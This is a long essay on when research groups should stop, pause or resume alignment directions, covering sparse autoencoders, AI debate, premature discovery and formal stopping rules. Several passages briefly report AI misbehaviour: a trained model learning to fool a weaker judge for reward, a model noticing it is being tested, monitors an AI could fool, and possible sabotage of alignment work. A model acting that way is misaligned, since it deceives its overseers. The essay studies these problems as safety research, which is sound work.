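The team couldn't say exactly why the method fell short. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would perform poorly. Or the autoencoders might have missed or distorted the right concepts, which better training could fix. The team wrote that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

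### Replies and later results

Because the experiments were public, critics could dispute particular parts of them. One commenter thought the test was unfair because it started from a human concept and checked whether the autoencoder had found it. The method was meant to find the model's own concepts, which might be slightly different. In the commenter's view, a better test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request. This objection is good if the goal is to understand a model, but weaker if the goal is to catch harmful prompts.

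Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model should now be much less hopeful. He had always treated autoencoders as a rough way of sorting a model's activity into groups, and thought they could still be useful for that. His team had used them to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any data that isolated gender. Marks acknowledged that a simpler method had since done well on the same task, so he was less confident that autoencoders would work on harder ones.

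Other studies have mostly been negative too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in a dataset about as well as autoencoders could, which weakens the one success that Smith and colleagues had reported.

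Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested the hope that autoencoders find a complete list of basic concepts. They found that the lists were incomplete and that units could often be broken down further. This paper and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues aren't fully independent confirmations, because two of the DeepMind authors also worked on the Kantamneni paper, and one of them, Neel Nanda, worked on both.

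*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* provides further separate evidence by comparing autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with ones trained on networks with random parameters. The two often got similar scores on automated tests of how interpretable their units were, and on how accurately they reproduced a network's activity, although a random network has learned no concepts. High scores on the usual measures are therefore weak evidence that the method works. The poor recovery of known features that Korznikov and colleagues found in artificial data supports this conclusion.

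Some results are more hopeful. In a test on biology-related misuse, Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for detectors built on autoencoders. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that autoencoders do badly because they have to cover every subject at once. When they trained one only on medical text, it reproduced the model's activity more accurately and found more specialised features. This suggests that the problem is fixable, but accurate reproduction is the sort of measure that had already misled the field. A stronger test would be whether a specialised autoencoder beats a linear probe on unfamiliar medical prompts.

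In December 2025, the team broadened its verdict and also turned away from complete reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. This is a reasonable argument for trying simple methods first. But the autoencoder experiments are not enough to support the broader verdict, because they tested only one tool, and other approaches to reverse-engineering might not share its faults.

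### A checklist for reading a declaration

These questions help to decide whether an announcement deserves to move someone from 50 to 86 percent, or only to 67.

- What exactly has the group given up? It may be a tool, an approach, a whole direction or the problem itself. If the wording is unclear, assume the narrowest reading until the group explains.
- How much effort did it spend? Four years may mean 35 researcher-years or 400. A reader may have to estimate this from staff lists and then remove the time that went into other projects.
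- What reasons does it give? "We found an obstacle that would also stop similar methods" is evidence against the direction. "We found something better to do" is a good reason to move, but it leaves the old direction about as promising as before.
- What would change the authors' minds? A group that names a result that would bring it back has given others something to try. If it can't think of one, it may have found a fundamental obstacle, or it may just be tired, so it helps to ask which.
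- Can outsiders check? If the work is private, the next best thing is to talk separately to several people who did it, including someone who wanted to continue. Repeated announcements by the same people count as one source.
- Has anyone succeeded since? A later success should pass the test that the original group failed. If it passes only an easier one, the declaration may still be right about the use that mattered.

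## Checking whether the direction was tried too early

Some research directions succeed years after sensible people gave up on them, because something those people lacked has since become available. These directions were *premature*. Any group that has failed would like to believe its own direction was premature, so the claim needs tests that could show it to be false.

### What a premature direction is missing

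In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge.

His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists knew of the result but couldn't do much with it. Many chemists believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, which would leave it no way to store information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium injects most of its DNA and leaves most of its protein outside. Within months, people were speculating about a genetic code.

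The idea also applies to a failed research direction, even though Avery had a result and a failed direction doesn't, because in both cases someone can try to describe the gap between the work and what people already know or can do.

The mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) argued in *You and Your Research* that what makes a problem important is having a reasonable way to attack it. He did not count time travel and antigravity as important problems, however valuable a solution would be, because no one had a reasonable way to attack them.

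This is an odd use of "important", and a risky one in alignment, where a problem can endanger people even if nobody knows how to attack it. It works better as advice about where to assign people this year. Hamming also noticed that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when they find one. Stent, by contrast, thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims, according to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book about his idea.

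A group that thinks it was too early should be able to answer these questions:

- What exactly is missing? An outsider should be able to tell from the answer whether it has arrived.
- Is it arriving? A steady trend or a team building the missing tool is evidence, but a general faith in progress isn't.
- Would it have got past attempts over the step where they failed?

The failure alone can't show whether the problem was impossible or only blocked. Suppose the invented group's problem had initially had a 20 percent chance of being impossible, a 20 percent chance of being blocked, and a 60 percent chance of being solvable by ordinary work. The group's 100 effective researcher-years were certain to fail if the problem was impossible or blocked, and had a two-thirds chance of failing if ordinary work could solve it. After the failure, the chances are 25, 25 and 50 percent. The chances that the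 problem is impossible and that it is blocked have risen equally, and they would remain equal after more failure.

Suppose the missing piece arrives and a blocked problem then becomes like a new one, with the original bounds of 10 and 10,000 researcher-years. Another 100 effective researcher-years would have a 16 percent chance of success, compared with 8 percent if nothing had arrived. The higher chance is a good reason to look at the problem again, though failure would still be much more likely than success.

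### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks with a single adjustable layer could and couldn't do.

One thing they can't do is tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the network answers yes when the active inputs' weights add up to more than a threshold *t*. It then needs

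*w*₁ > *t*, *w*₂ > *t*, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* and *t* ≥ 0

These conditions contradict each other. If each weight is more than *t*, their sum is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*.

Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, because the unit can cancel the signal when both inputs are on. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train hidden units. Minsky and Papert guessed that networks with more layers would prove sterile, but they called testing this guess an important research problem.

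Several groups had left the field before the book appeared. A team at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to robotics, and Rosenblatt struggled to get money for large projects before he died in 1971. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He acknowledged that there was some hostility behind the work.

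Sara Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces when the missing pieces arrived.

| Missing input | When it arrived | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Invented in 1963, then reinvented in 1976 and again in the 1980s | A way to train hidden units |
| Convolutional networks | 1982, combined with backpropagation in 1989 | A design suited to images |
| Convenient software | From 1992, with better tools from 2002 | Faster experiments |
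| Graphics processors used for training | 2000s | Enough computing power for networks with many layers |

Hooker blames the delay largely on hardware. Training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors lost time moving those numbers over a limited connection to memory. Graphics processors, built for video games, could do many of the multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors. Performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as networks got deeper.

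In 1970, a supporter of neural networks could have named the missing training method and explained how it would get around the limits described in *Perceptrons*. The supporter would have had trouble showing that the method was coming, even though by Hooker's dates it had existed since 1963. A group should therefore search neighbouring fields for a missing method before deciding to wait for it.

The training method was only part of what was missing. In the 1980s, a network with a hidden unit learned the two-input task, but Papert pointed out that it took 2,232 rounds of training. He thought enthusiasts were seriously exaggerating the power of the new networks. The enthusiasts were right about the direction, but the hardware that made it work on a large scale didn't arrive for another two decades.

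People retell this case because it turned out well, but an idea can be ahead of its time and still be wrong. In the 1960s Rosenblatt also studied whether rats could acquire memories from extracts of other rats' brains. Stent used memory transfer as an example of an idea that was premature "whether true or false", and noted that the experiments were difficult to repeat. Memory transfer has never revived the way neural networks did.

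### Debate waited for language models

Debate, where Wentworth's imaginary Bob made small, steady gains, is a clear case in alignment. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to win arguments before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so agents trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

Debate could let a judge settle questions too large to check directly. Suppose one agent states how many primes are below a million and how many fall in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. The opponent picks that half, the first agent splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, the same idea covers a very large class of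 problems.

"AI Safety via Debate" noted in 2018 that the dialogue systems it needed were still far from human performance. Its experiment instead had two agents argue about which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

While the language models were improving, other researchers tested debates between people. In 2020, they found a serious problem called *obfuscated arguments*, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes. A dishonest debater can give a long, complicated argument that an honest one can't answer briefly. In 2022, short debates about reading passages didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't.

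Later results have been better but uneven. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. At a given gap in skill, debate worked best, but all four methods worked less well as the stronger system improved.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them. Leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

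*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model, which is closer to debate's original purpose. The model solved maths problems, and a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and fell much less afterwards. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy. The critic needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it won almost every time by writing more.

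People also seem to benefit from debates between current models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about little-known technologies. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser brought no improvement. They also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges ranged from significant gains to declines.

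Capable language models therefore removed one obstacle, since researchers can now run real debates and train models on them. They haven't clearly solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, and better debaters might make it worse. A theoretical proposal from 2025 addresses this problem, but the debate experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, still called the evidence for debate mainly theoretical. That description understates the training results but seems fair for the complicated work that companies now give AI agents.

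Language models also helped with teaching AI what people value. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether this was possible. At the time, many systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments. Training on vast amounts of human writing has since given models a good grasp of human values as a by-product. They may still not act on those values when they are much more capable than people. Jan Leike of Anthropic told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models weren't yet really superhuman.

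### Lakatos's test and the missing time limit

Before 2023, supporters of debate could blame every disappointing result on the debaters not being good enough yet. They were partly right, but supporters of any direction could make a similar excuse forever.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge such excuses in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). A research programme has a core of ideas that its supporters protect and a set of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away known results.

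By this test, Elasky and colleagues' account of when debate works is promising but unproven. They derived it from the same five pairs of models it explains, and they call it a hypothesis. Correctly predicting which of the next ten pairs benefit from debate would be progress in Lakatos's sense.

Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that the test cannot rule out a programme unless it sets a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time. But any fixed limit looks arbitrary, because the recovery might come a year after it. Neural networks are a good example, because a strict limit in the 1970s would have ended work that later succeeded.

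Lakatos's best reply is in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), where he argues that people can rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking. He also allows that funders can rationally refuse to pay for it.

Feyerabend could say that this allows everyone to do as they like. That is true of individual researchers, but a funder has limited money and often needs an answer by a certain date. It can use these constraints to set a time limit without relying on the philosophy of science. A funder that needed results by 1980 would have been right to stop funding neural networks in 1970, even though they eventually worked.

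### What AI's mathematical results show

For many directions, AI that can do research is now the missing input most likely to arrive, and its successes in mathematics show how suddenly a long record of failure can end. Mathematicians tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that month, found with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

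OpenAI had announced a broader set of results the month before. An unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly after a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

These results show that a record of human failure measures how hard a problem is for people with the tools they had. It may be weak evidence of how a new kind of researcher would do. For example, the Riemann hypothesis went 167 years without a proof, and anyone who concluded from this that it would stay open for another century was badly wrong.

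But we can't infer from these results that AI will solve 9 percent of the hard problems in another field. The 4,000 were all mathematical questions, not a random sample of hard problems, and some open questions in mathematics have had little serious attention. The 372 also include problems on which the model made only partial progress. On the other hand, a single prompt is a very light attempt, so the model's lack of progress on the other 3,600 or so is weak evidence that they are hard for AI.

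Mathematical proofs are also unusually easy to check. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Nobody could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

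### Why alignment research may be harder to automate

No tool can check whether a proposed training method will keep a very capable model honest in the way that Lean checks a mathematical proof. Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* People can judge some alignment research through experiments or formal proofs, as in other sciences, but neither helps much with what he calls *conceptual* research. There, people have to think about an argument and decide whether they believe it. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

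Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer accepts all 10. If the reviewer also accepts 1 percent of the flawed proposals, about half of the accepted proposals will be sound. If the reviewer instead accepts 20 percent of the flawed ones, only about 5 percent of the accepted proposals will be sound. Producing ten times as many proposals would leave either share unchanged and give people ten times as many to sort through.

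Debate might help here. In the three pairs where it worked, it cut the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. A similar reduction would lower the reviewer's rate from 20 percent to between 10 and 13 percent, but more than nine in ten accepted proposals would still be flawed.

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. He suggests first automating the research that people can test, then using it to build better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments to find out which oversight methods catch planted mistakes. He also points out that companies will want to solve many of the same evaluation problems for other kinds of work.

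One reader of the essay replied that it is much easier to confirm a flaw the AI points out than to confirm its claim that nothing is missing. This seems right, and it limits how far the plan can go without better tools for inspecting the AI itself. This difficulty is more worrying if the AI might deliberately sabotage the work, a possibility Carlsmith treats separately.

Whether AI is the missing input therefore depends on where a direction got stuck. AI is more likely to be what was missing in adversarial robustness, where a computer can score each attempt, than in eliciting latent knowledge, where people would first need a way to recognise an honest answer.

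### Waiting or working now

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do researchers' work differ widely. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that it will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and that milestone covers much more than research.

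Stopping all work to wait would be reckless when there is so much disagreement, but a group can spend part of its time making its problem easier for AI to work on. It can write a precise statement of the problem, document the failed attempts, and build tests that distinguish real solutions from ones that only look convincing.

Suppose ten people in the invented group have one year. If they attack the problem directly, they add 10 effective researcher-years, and any AI agents that arrive in time will later add 100. If they spend the year preparing, they add nothing themselves, but better tests let the agents add 300. Suppose also that the problem is soluble and that there is an even chance of the agents arriving in time. The log-uniform model then gives

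chance of success after direct work = 1/2 × ln(210/100) / ln 100 + 1/2 × ln(110/100) / ln 100 = 9 percent

chance of success after preparing = 1/2 × ln(400/100) / ln 100 = 15 percent

On these numbers, preparing is better if the agents have more than about a 13 percent chance of arriving in time. The weakest assumption is that a year of preparation would triple the agents' useful output. If it raised that output only from 100 to 110, direct work would be better.

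There are also good reasons for some people to keep working on the problem. AI that can do the research may arrive so soon before dangerous AI that nobody has time to use it properly. People who stop working on a problem may also get worse at judging other people's solutions. And if the slower forecasts are right, a group that only prepares could lose twenty years. A sensible compromise would put most people on tests and documentation and leave two or three on the approach that seems least likely to benefit from AI.

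It is safer to delay work on the whole problem if current systems can be kept under control without it. If a company already acts as if the problem were solved, for instance by trusting a monitor that an AI could fool, waiting for a better research tool doesn't reduce the risk. The company would have to limit what the system can do until the problem is solved.

### Writing a condition for resuming

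A group that pauses a direction should write down the conditions for resuming it. A good condition describes the step where past attempts failed and a test of whether that step is now possible. "When AI is more capable" is useless as a condition, because some model will satisfy it every few months.

Suppose the invented group stopped because it couldn't reliably tell sound proposals from flawed ones. It could collect 50 arguments that experts agree are sound and 50 with known flaws, including some that took experts months to find. Its condition might then read:

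> The leading models should be tested as reviewers every six months. If one identifies the flaw in at least 40 of the 50 flawed arguments and rejects no more than 5 of the 50 sound ones, work should resume with five people for one year, starting by using that model on the two approaches that failed for lack of a reliable check. If no model has passed by the end of 2028, it would be worth reconsidering whether reviewing was the obstacle.

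The group should name one person to run the test and reserve some money for the restart, or nobody may be able to act on the result. It should also keep the arguments private, because a model trained on them may recognise the flaws without being able to find new ones.

Passing would justify only a year's trial, because the missing ability might be one of several. If researchers had decided in 1970 to resume work on neural networks once a network could solve the two-input task, they would have resumed in the 1980s. That would have been a good time for a small team to return, but much too early to count on a large practical success. Before adding more people, the group could require a second, harder result, such as a reviewer that finds a serious flaw the experts had missed.

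Someone should also watch for inputs the group didn't think of. The training method that neural networks needed came partly from outside the field, and their hardware was developed for video games. Once a year, a former member could spend a few days asking people in neighbouring fields whether anything new is relevant to the problem, using the record of failed attempts to show them where the work got stuck.

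## Setting a stopping rule

A group that has written down when it would resume a direction should also write down when it would stop. The simplest rule is to weigh one more researcher-year against the progress it is likely to bring.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a direction is workable with probability *p*. If it is, success comes at a constant rate *r* per researcher-year; otherwise it never comes. Success is worth *v*. Each researcher-year means giving up value *c*, including what the researcher could have achieved in the best alternative job. If the group measures value in researcher-years of its next-best work, *c* is 1, and a *v* of 500 means it would give up 500 such years for a solution.

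Each failed year makes the direction look less workable. After *n* of them,

chance that it is workable = *p* × e^(−*rn*) / (*p* × e^(−*rn*) + 1 − *p*)

The expected return on the next year is *r* times this updated chance times *v*. Writing *p* for the updated chance, the group should stop when

*r* × *p* × *v* = *c*

The stopping rule doesn't need to look more than a year ahead, because the chance of success only falls while the work keeps failing. If the next year of work isn't worth doing, no later year will be.

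If *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0.02, *v* = 500 and *c* = 1, the group should stop when the chance that the direction is tractable falls to 1 / (0.02 × 500), or 10 percent. The odds start at 1 to 1 and have to fall to 1 to 9, which takes ln 9 / 0.02, or about 110 researcher-years without success.

At 100 researcher-years, the hypothetical direction has a 12 percent chance of being workable. The next researcher-year has a 0.24 percent chance of success, close to the 0.22 percent given by the log-uniform prior for a soluble problem. Its expected return is 1.2. The direction is therefore close to the stopping point, which a team of ten would reach in about a year.

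| Change to the example | Chance at which to stop | Researcher-years at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 110 |
| Success is worth ten times as much (*v* = 5,000) | 1% | 230 |
| A year costs three times as much (*c* = 3) | 30% | 42 |
| The starting chance is lower (*p* = 0.2) | 10% | 41 |
| Success comes more slowly (*r* = 0.01) | 20% | 139 |
| Success comes faster (*r* = 0.04) | 5% | 74 |

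In this example, making a solution worth ten times as much only about doubles the time the group should spend on the direction, even though people often defend an alignment direction by pointing to how much a solution would be worth. The stopping point also depends heavily on the group's alternatives. If a better one triples what the group gives up for each year it spends here, the group should have left at 42 researcher-years, even though the direction itself hasn't changed.

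Small errors in the stopping point make little difference. Stopping at 100 researcher-years instead of 110 loses less than one researcher-year of expected value. Continuing for 20 years past the stopping point loses about three, and continuing for 50 loses about 17.

A group that follows the rule will still abandon some good work, since one in nine workable directions would produce nothing in 110 researcher-years. In practice the losses can be much larger. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) fitted a stopping model to proposals for internet standards and estimated that 60 percent were publishable but only a third of those survived review. If no bad proposals got through, half of the ones people dropped were good. Dropping some of these good proposals may still have been sensible, because their authors had other things to do.

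### When the success rate is uncertain

The group is unlikely to know *r*. Suppose a workable direction is equally likely to be fast, with a rate of 0.035, or slow, with a rate of 0.005. The average is still 0.02, but the group should now stop at about 80 researcher-years, when the direction still has a 27 percent chance of being workable. By then the group has nearly ruled out the fast version, and the slow one isn't worth waiting for. A one-in-four chance that the direction is workable is therefore a poor reason to continue without an estimate of how long success would take.

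Uncertainty about *r* also makes the value of a solution matter much more. With the fast and slow versions, a tenfold increase in *v* moves the stopping point from 80 researcher-years to about 500, because a few decades of failure are hardly any evidence against a slow direction. Under the Pareto distribution from earlier, where the chance of success in the next year is 0.235 divided by the effort so far, the group should stop at

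0.235 × *v* / *c*

researcher-years. That is 118 for a *v* of 500, close to the original answer, but 1,175 for a *v* of 5,000. Two people could therefore agree about when to stop work on an ordinary problem and disagree by a factor of five about a very valuable one.

I don't think the threshold rule can settle that disagreement. Someone who wants to continue for hundreds of researcher-years because the stakes are so high is relying on slow success, and should be able to explain why it is plausible for this direction.

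### How partial results change the stopping point

The rule so far treats every year without a solution the same, but a good milestone gives the group more evidence. The milestone in the earlier example has an 80 percent chance of being reached if the direction is workable and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Reaching it multiplies the odds that the direction is workable by four, which cancels out about 69 researcher-years of failure. For the invented direction, the chance of being workable would rise from 12 percent to 35 percent, and the stopping point would move from 110 researcher-years to 179. If the group missed the milestone, the chance would drop to 3 percent and the group should stop immediately.

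Before it starts, the group can write into the rule that it will stop at 110 effective researcher-years, or at 179 if it has reached the milestone.

Running a test can also be worthwhile after a group reaches the simple rule's stopping point. When the chance that the direction is workable is 10 percent, the group has a 26 percent chance of passing this test. If it passes, the chance that the direction is workable rises to 31 percent, and continuing from there is worth about 56 researcher-years on average. The option to take the test is therefore worth about 14 researcher-years. Before closing the direction, a group that has reached its limit should ask whether there is still a decisive test that would take little work.

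For some projects, people can see roughly how much work is left. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a project that moves towards its target as people work on it but also drifts forwards and backwards at random. The funder's best policy is to abandon the project when it falls too far from the target, with no time limit. In one case with an exact solution, the distance worth tolerating grows with the square root of the gain from finishing over quitting, so quadrupling the gain only doubles the distance.

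If the funder can see how hard the team is working, it should hold on longer when random swings in progress are larger, because it can benefit from a lucky advance and still leave after a setback. If effort is hidden, the funder has to pay for results that depend partly on luck. This makes the work more expensive, so the funder should give up sooner and choose less ambitious targets. In Bonatti and colleagues' model, the funder can also pay a fixed cost to restart with a new approach, which is worthwhile once progress falls below a certain level.

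This kind of rule suits adversarial training on the standard image task. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would still take nearly a billion times more computing, so scaling up the method should stop even if the work began recently. The rule suits ELK much less well, because nobody can measure how far a reporter is from being honest in the cases that matter. The model also assumes that enough work will always finish the project, which may not be true of an alignment problem.

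### Choosing among several directions

The threshold rule requires someone to supply the value of the best alternative, whereas other models calculate it from the alternatives themselves.

Martin Weitzman's 1979 model is about the order in which to open boxes with uncertain prizes when a searcher must pay to open each box and can keep only one prize. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example that applies equally well to pilot studies. Suppose a group already has a method worth 10. Study A costs 1 and has an even chance of producing a method worth 14. Study B also costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of producing a method worth 18. A failed study produces nothing.

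If the group can run only one study, it should choose A, which has an expected gain of 1, compared with 0.6 for B. But if it can run both, it should start with B. Starting with B and running A only if B fails is worth 11.4 on average, while the reverse order is worth 11.3.

Weitzman's rule finds the right order by giving each study an index, which is how good an existing method would have to be for the study's expected gain to equal its cost. For A this is 12, because an even chance of improving from 12 to 14 has an expected gain of 1, the same as the cost. For B it is 13. The group should run the study with the highest index first, and stop when its best method is worth more than every remaining index. A study that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth running early, because the group can fall back on something else if it fails.

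John Gittins found a similar rule for projects that take many steps. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) describes a project's index as the price of time at which the project is just worth putting on hold. The best policy is always to work on the project with the highest index.

For a direction that fits the threshold rule, the index is *r* × *p* × *v*, which is 1.19 for the invented direction. If a newer direction has a 30 percent chance of being workable, a success rate of 0.01 and the same value, its index is 1.5, and the group should switch to it. After about 31 researcher-years without success on the newer direction, its index would fall to 1.19 too. The group should then resume work on the older direction, dividing its time between the two to keep their indices equal.

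The proof that this policy is best requires projects to be independent and to stay unchanged while nobody works on them. Neither condition fits alignment very well. Two directions may rely on the same assumption, and an idle one can improve because of work elsewhere, as debate did when language models got better. Scully and Terenin point out that the index often performs well even where it isn't optimal, so it is still reasonable to use for a first ranking. The group should recalculate it when something relevant changes, including for directions it has shelved.

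### When the alternative is to look for something new

A group often has no second direction ready and would have to search for one. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) treats that search as the only alternative to continuing. It finds that a group should leave sooner if new projects turn up quickly, or if workable projects tend to succeed quickly. A group should stay longer if the project had a better chance at the start, if people tend to find out when a project is hopeless, or if the group discounts the future more heavily.

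*When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, says that a project's starting chance of success barely affects when to stop if that chance is below about 50 percent. It adds that a fairly accurate limit depends on just two rates, the rate at which new projects arrive and the rate at which success arrives.

A simplified version shows why. Ignore discounting, and suppose that hopeless projects never reveal themselves and that a search finds new directions at a rate *s* per researcher-year, each with the same *p* and *r* as the last. The limit *T* that produces the most successes per researcher-year then satisfies

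e^(*rT*) = 1 + *rT* + *r* / (*s* × (1 − *p*))

The starting chance appears only in 1 − *p*, which changes little when *p* is small. If every direction is a long shot, then so is the one the group would find next, and a low chance is no reason to hurry towards it. With *r* = 0.02, the limits are:

| Average search for a new direction | Limit if 10% of directions are workable | Limit if 50% are workable |
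|---|---|---|
| 5 researcher-years | 22 | 29 |
| 20 researcher-years | 41 | 52 |
| 100 researcher-years | 78 | 97 |

The invented group's limit of 110 makes sense here only if finding an equally good direction would take about 146 researcher-years. If it would take 20, the group should have moved on at 52. People deciding whether to stop may find it more useful to ask how long the last few good new ideas took to find than to have the usual argument about the old direction's prospects.

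Finding a new direction in alignment may take a long time, since most entries to ARC's 2022 contest lacked new approaches. Later directions may also be worse than earlier ones if people try their best ideas first, which this version of the model doesn't account for. If people could check AI agents' proposals quickly, the agents could shorten the search, and that would be a reason to leave old directions sooner.

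### The case for never stopping

All these rules end an unsuccessful project after a finite time. In the usual models of research as experimentation, such as Bergemann and Hege's 2005 work on financing innovation, each failure makes the researcher more pessimistic until continuing isn't worthwhile. But Benkert and Letina (2025) find in *Never-ending Search for Innovation* that a search worth starting should continue until it succeeds, even if that means searching forever.

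In 1880 Alphonse Laveran discovered the parasite that causes malaria, but nobody knew how it passed between people. Researchers could test soil cheaply or dissect mosquitoes at greater expense. If they didn't find the parasite in soil, their methods might have been unable to detect it anywhere. But if their methods could detect it and it had only one route, ruling out soil made mosquitoes more likely.

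One model assumes that a problem has infinitely many possible approaches, at most one of which works. Trying an approach shows whether it works, and the effort required rises without limit from one approach to the next. Each failure lowers the chance that any solution exists but raises the chance that each remaining approach is the right one. An approach that took slightly too much effort to be worth trying before a failure can therefore become worth trying after it.

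Suppose a solution is worth 500 researcher-years and has an even chance of existing. Trying every approach would take 100 researcher-years if they all cost as little as the cheapest, but an approach halfway down the list costs twice as much as the cheapest, and one three quarters of the way down costs four times as much. A searcher who treats each round as possibly the last would try the first 60 percent of approaches, then another 12 percent, then 2.4 percent, then about 0.5 percent. (Benkert and Letina's searcher also looks ahead, which would change the size of the rounds.)

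This search never ends, but it never covers more than 75 percent of the approaches or takes more than 139 researcher-years in total. The first two rounds use 127 of those years, so for a funder the search is close to a finite budget with a very small allowance afterwards.

Benkert and Letina use their result to criticise a suggestion from McCardle and colleagues that researchers set an "alarm clock" to end a search on time. They argue that an outsider may mistake a rational search for stubbornness, and should look at whether the effort is shrinking as well as whether it continues. That warning is useful when two people have continued an agenda for years, but it is a weak defence of an agenda that has as many people working on it as it did before its main approaches failed.

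The disagreement with the finite rules comes from a few assumptions. In Weitzman's model, a searcher learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one, and so has no reason to go on after trying the promising ones. The threshold rule covers only one direction, whose failures can only count against it. Search can also end if all the approaches require the same resources and one of them is certain to work, because then it makes sense to try them all.

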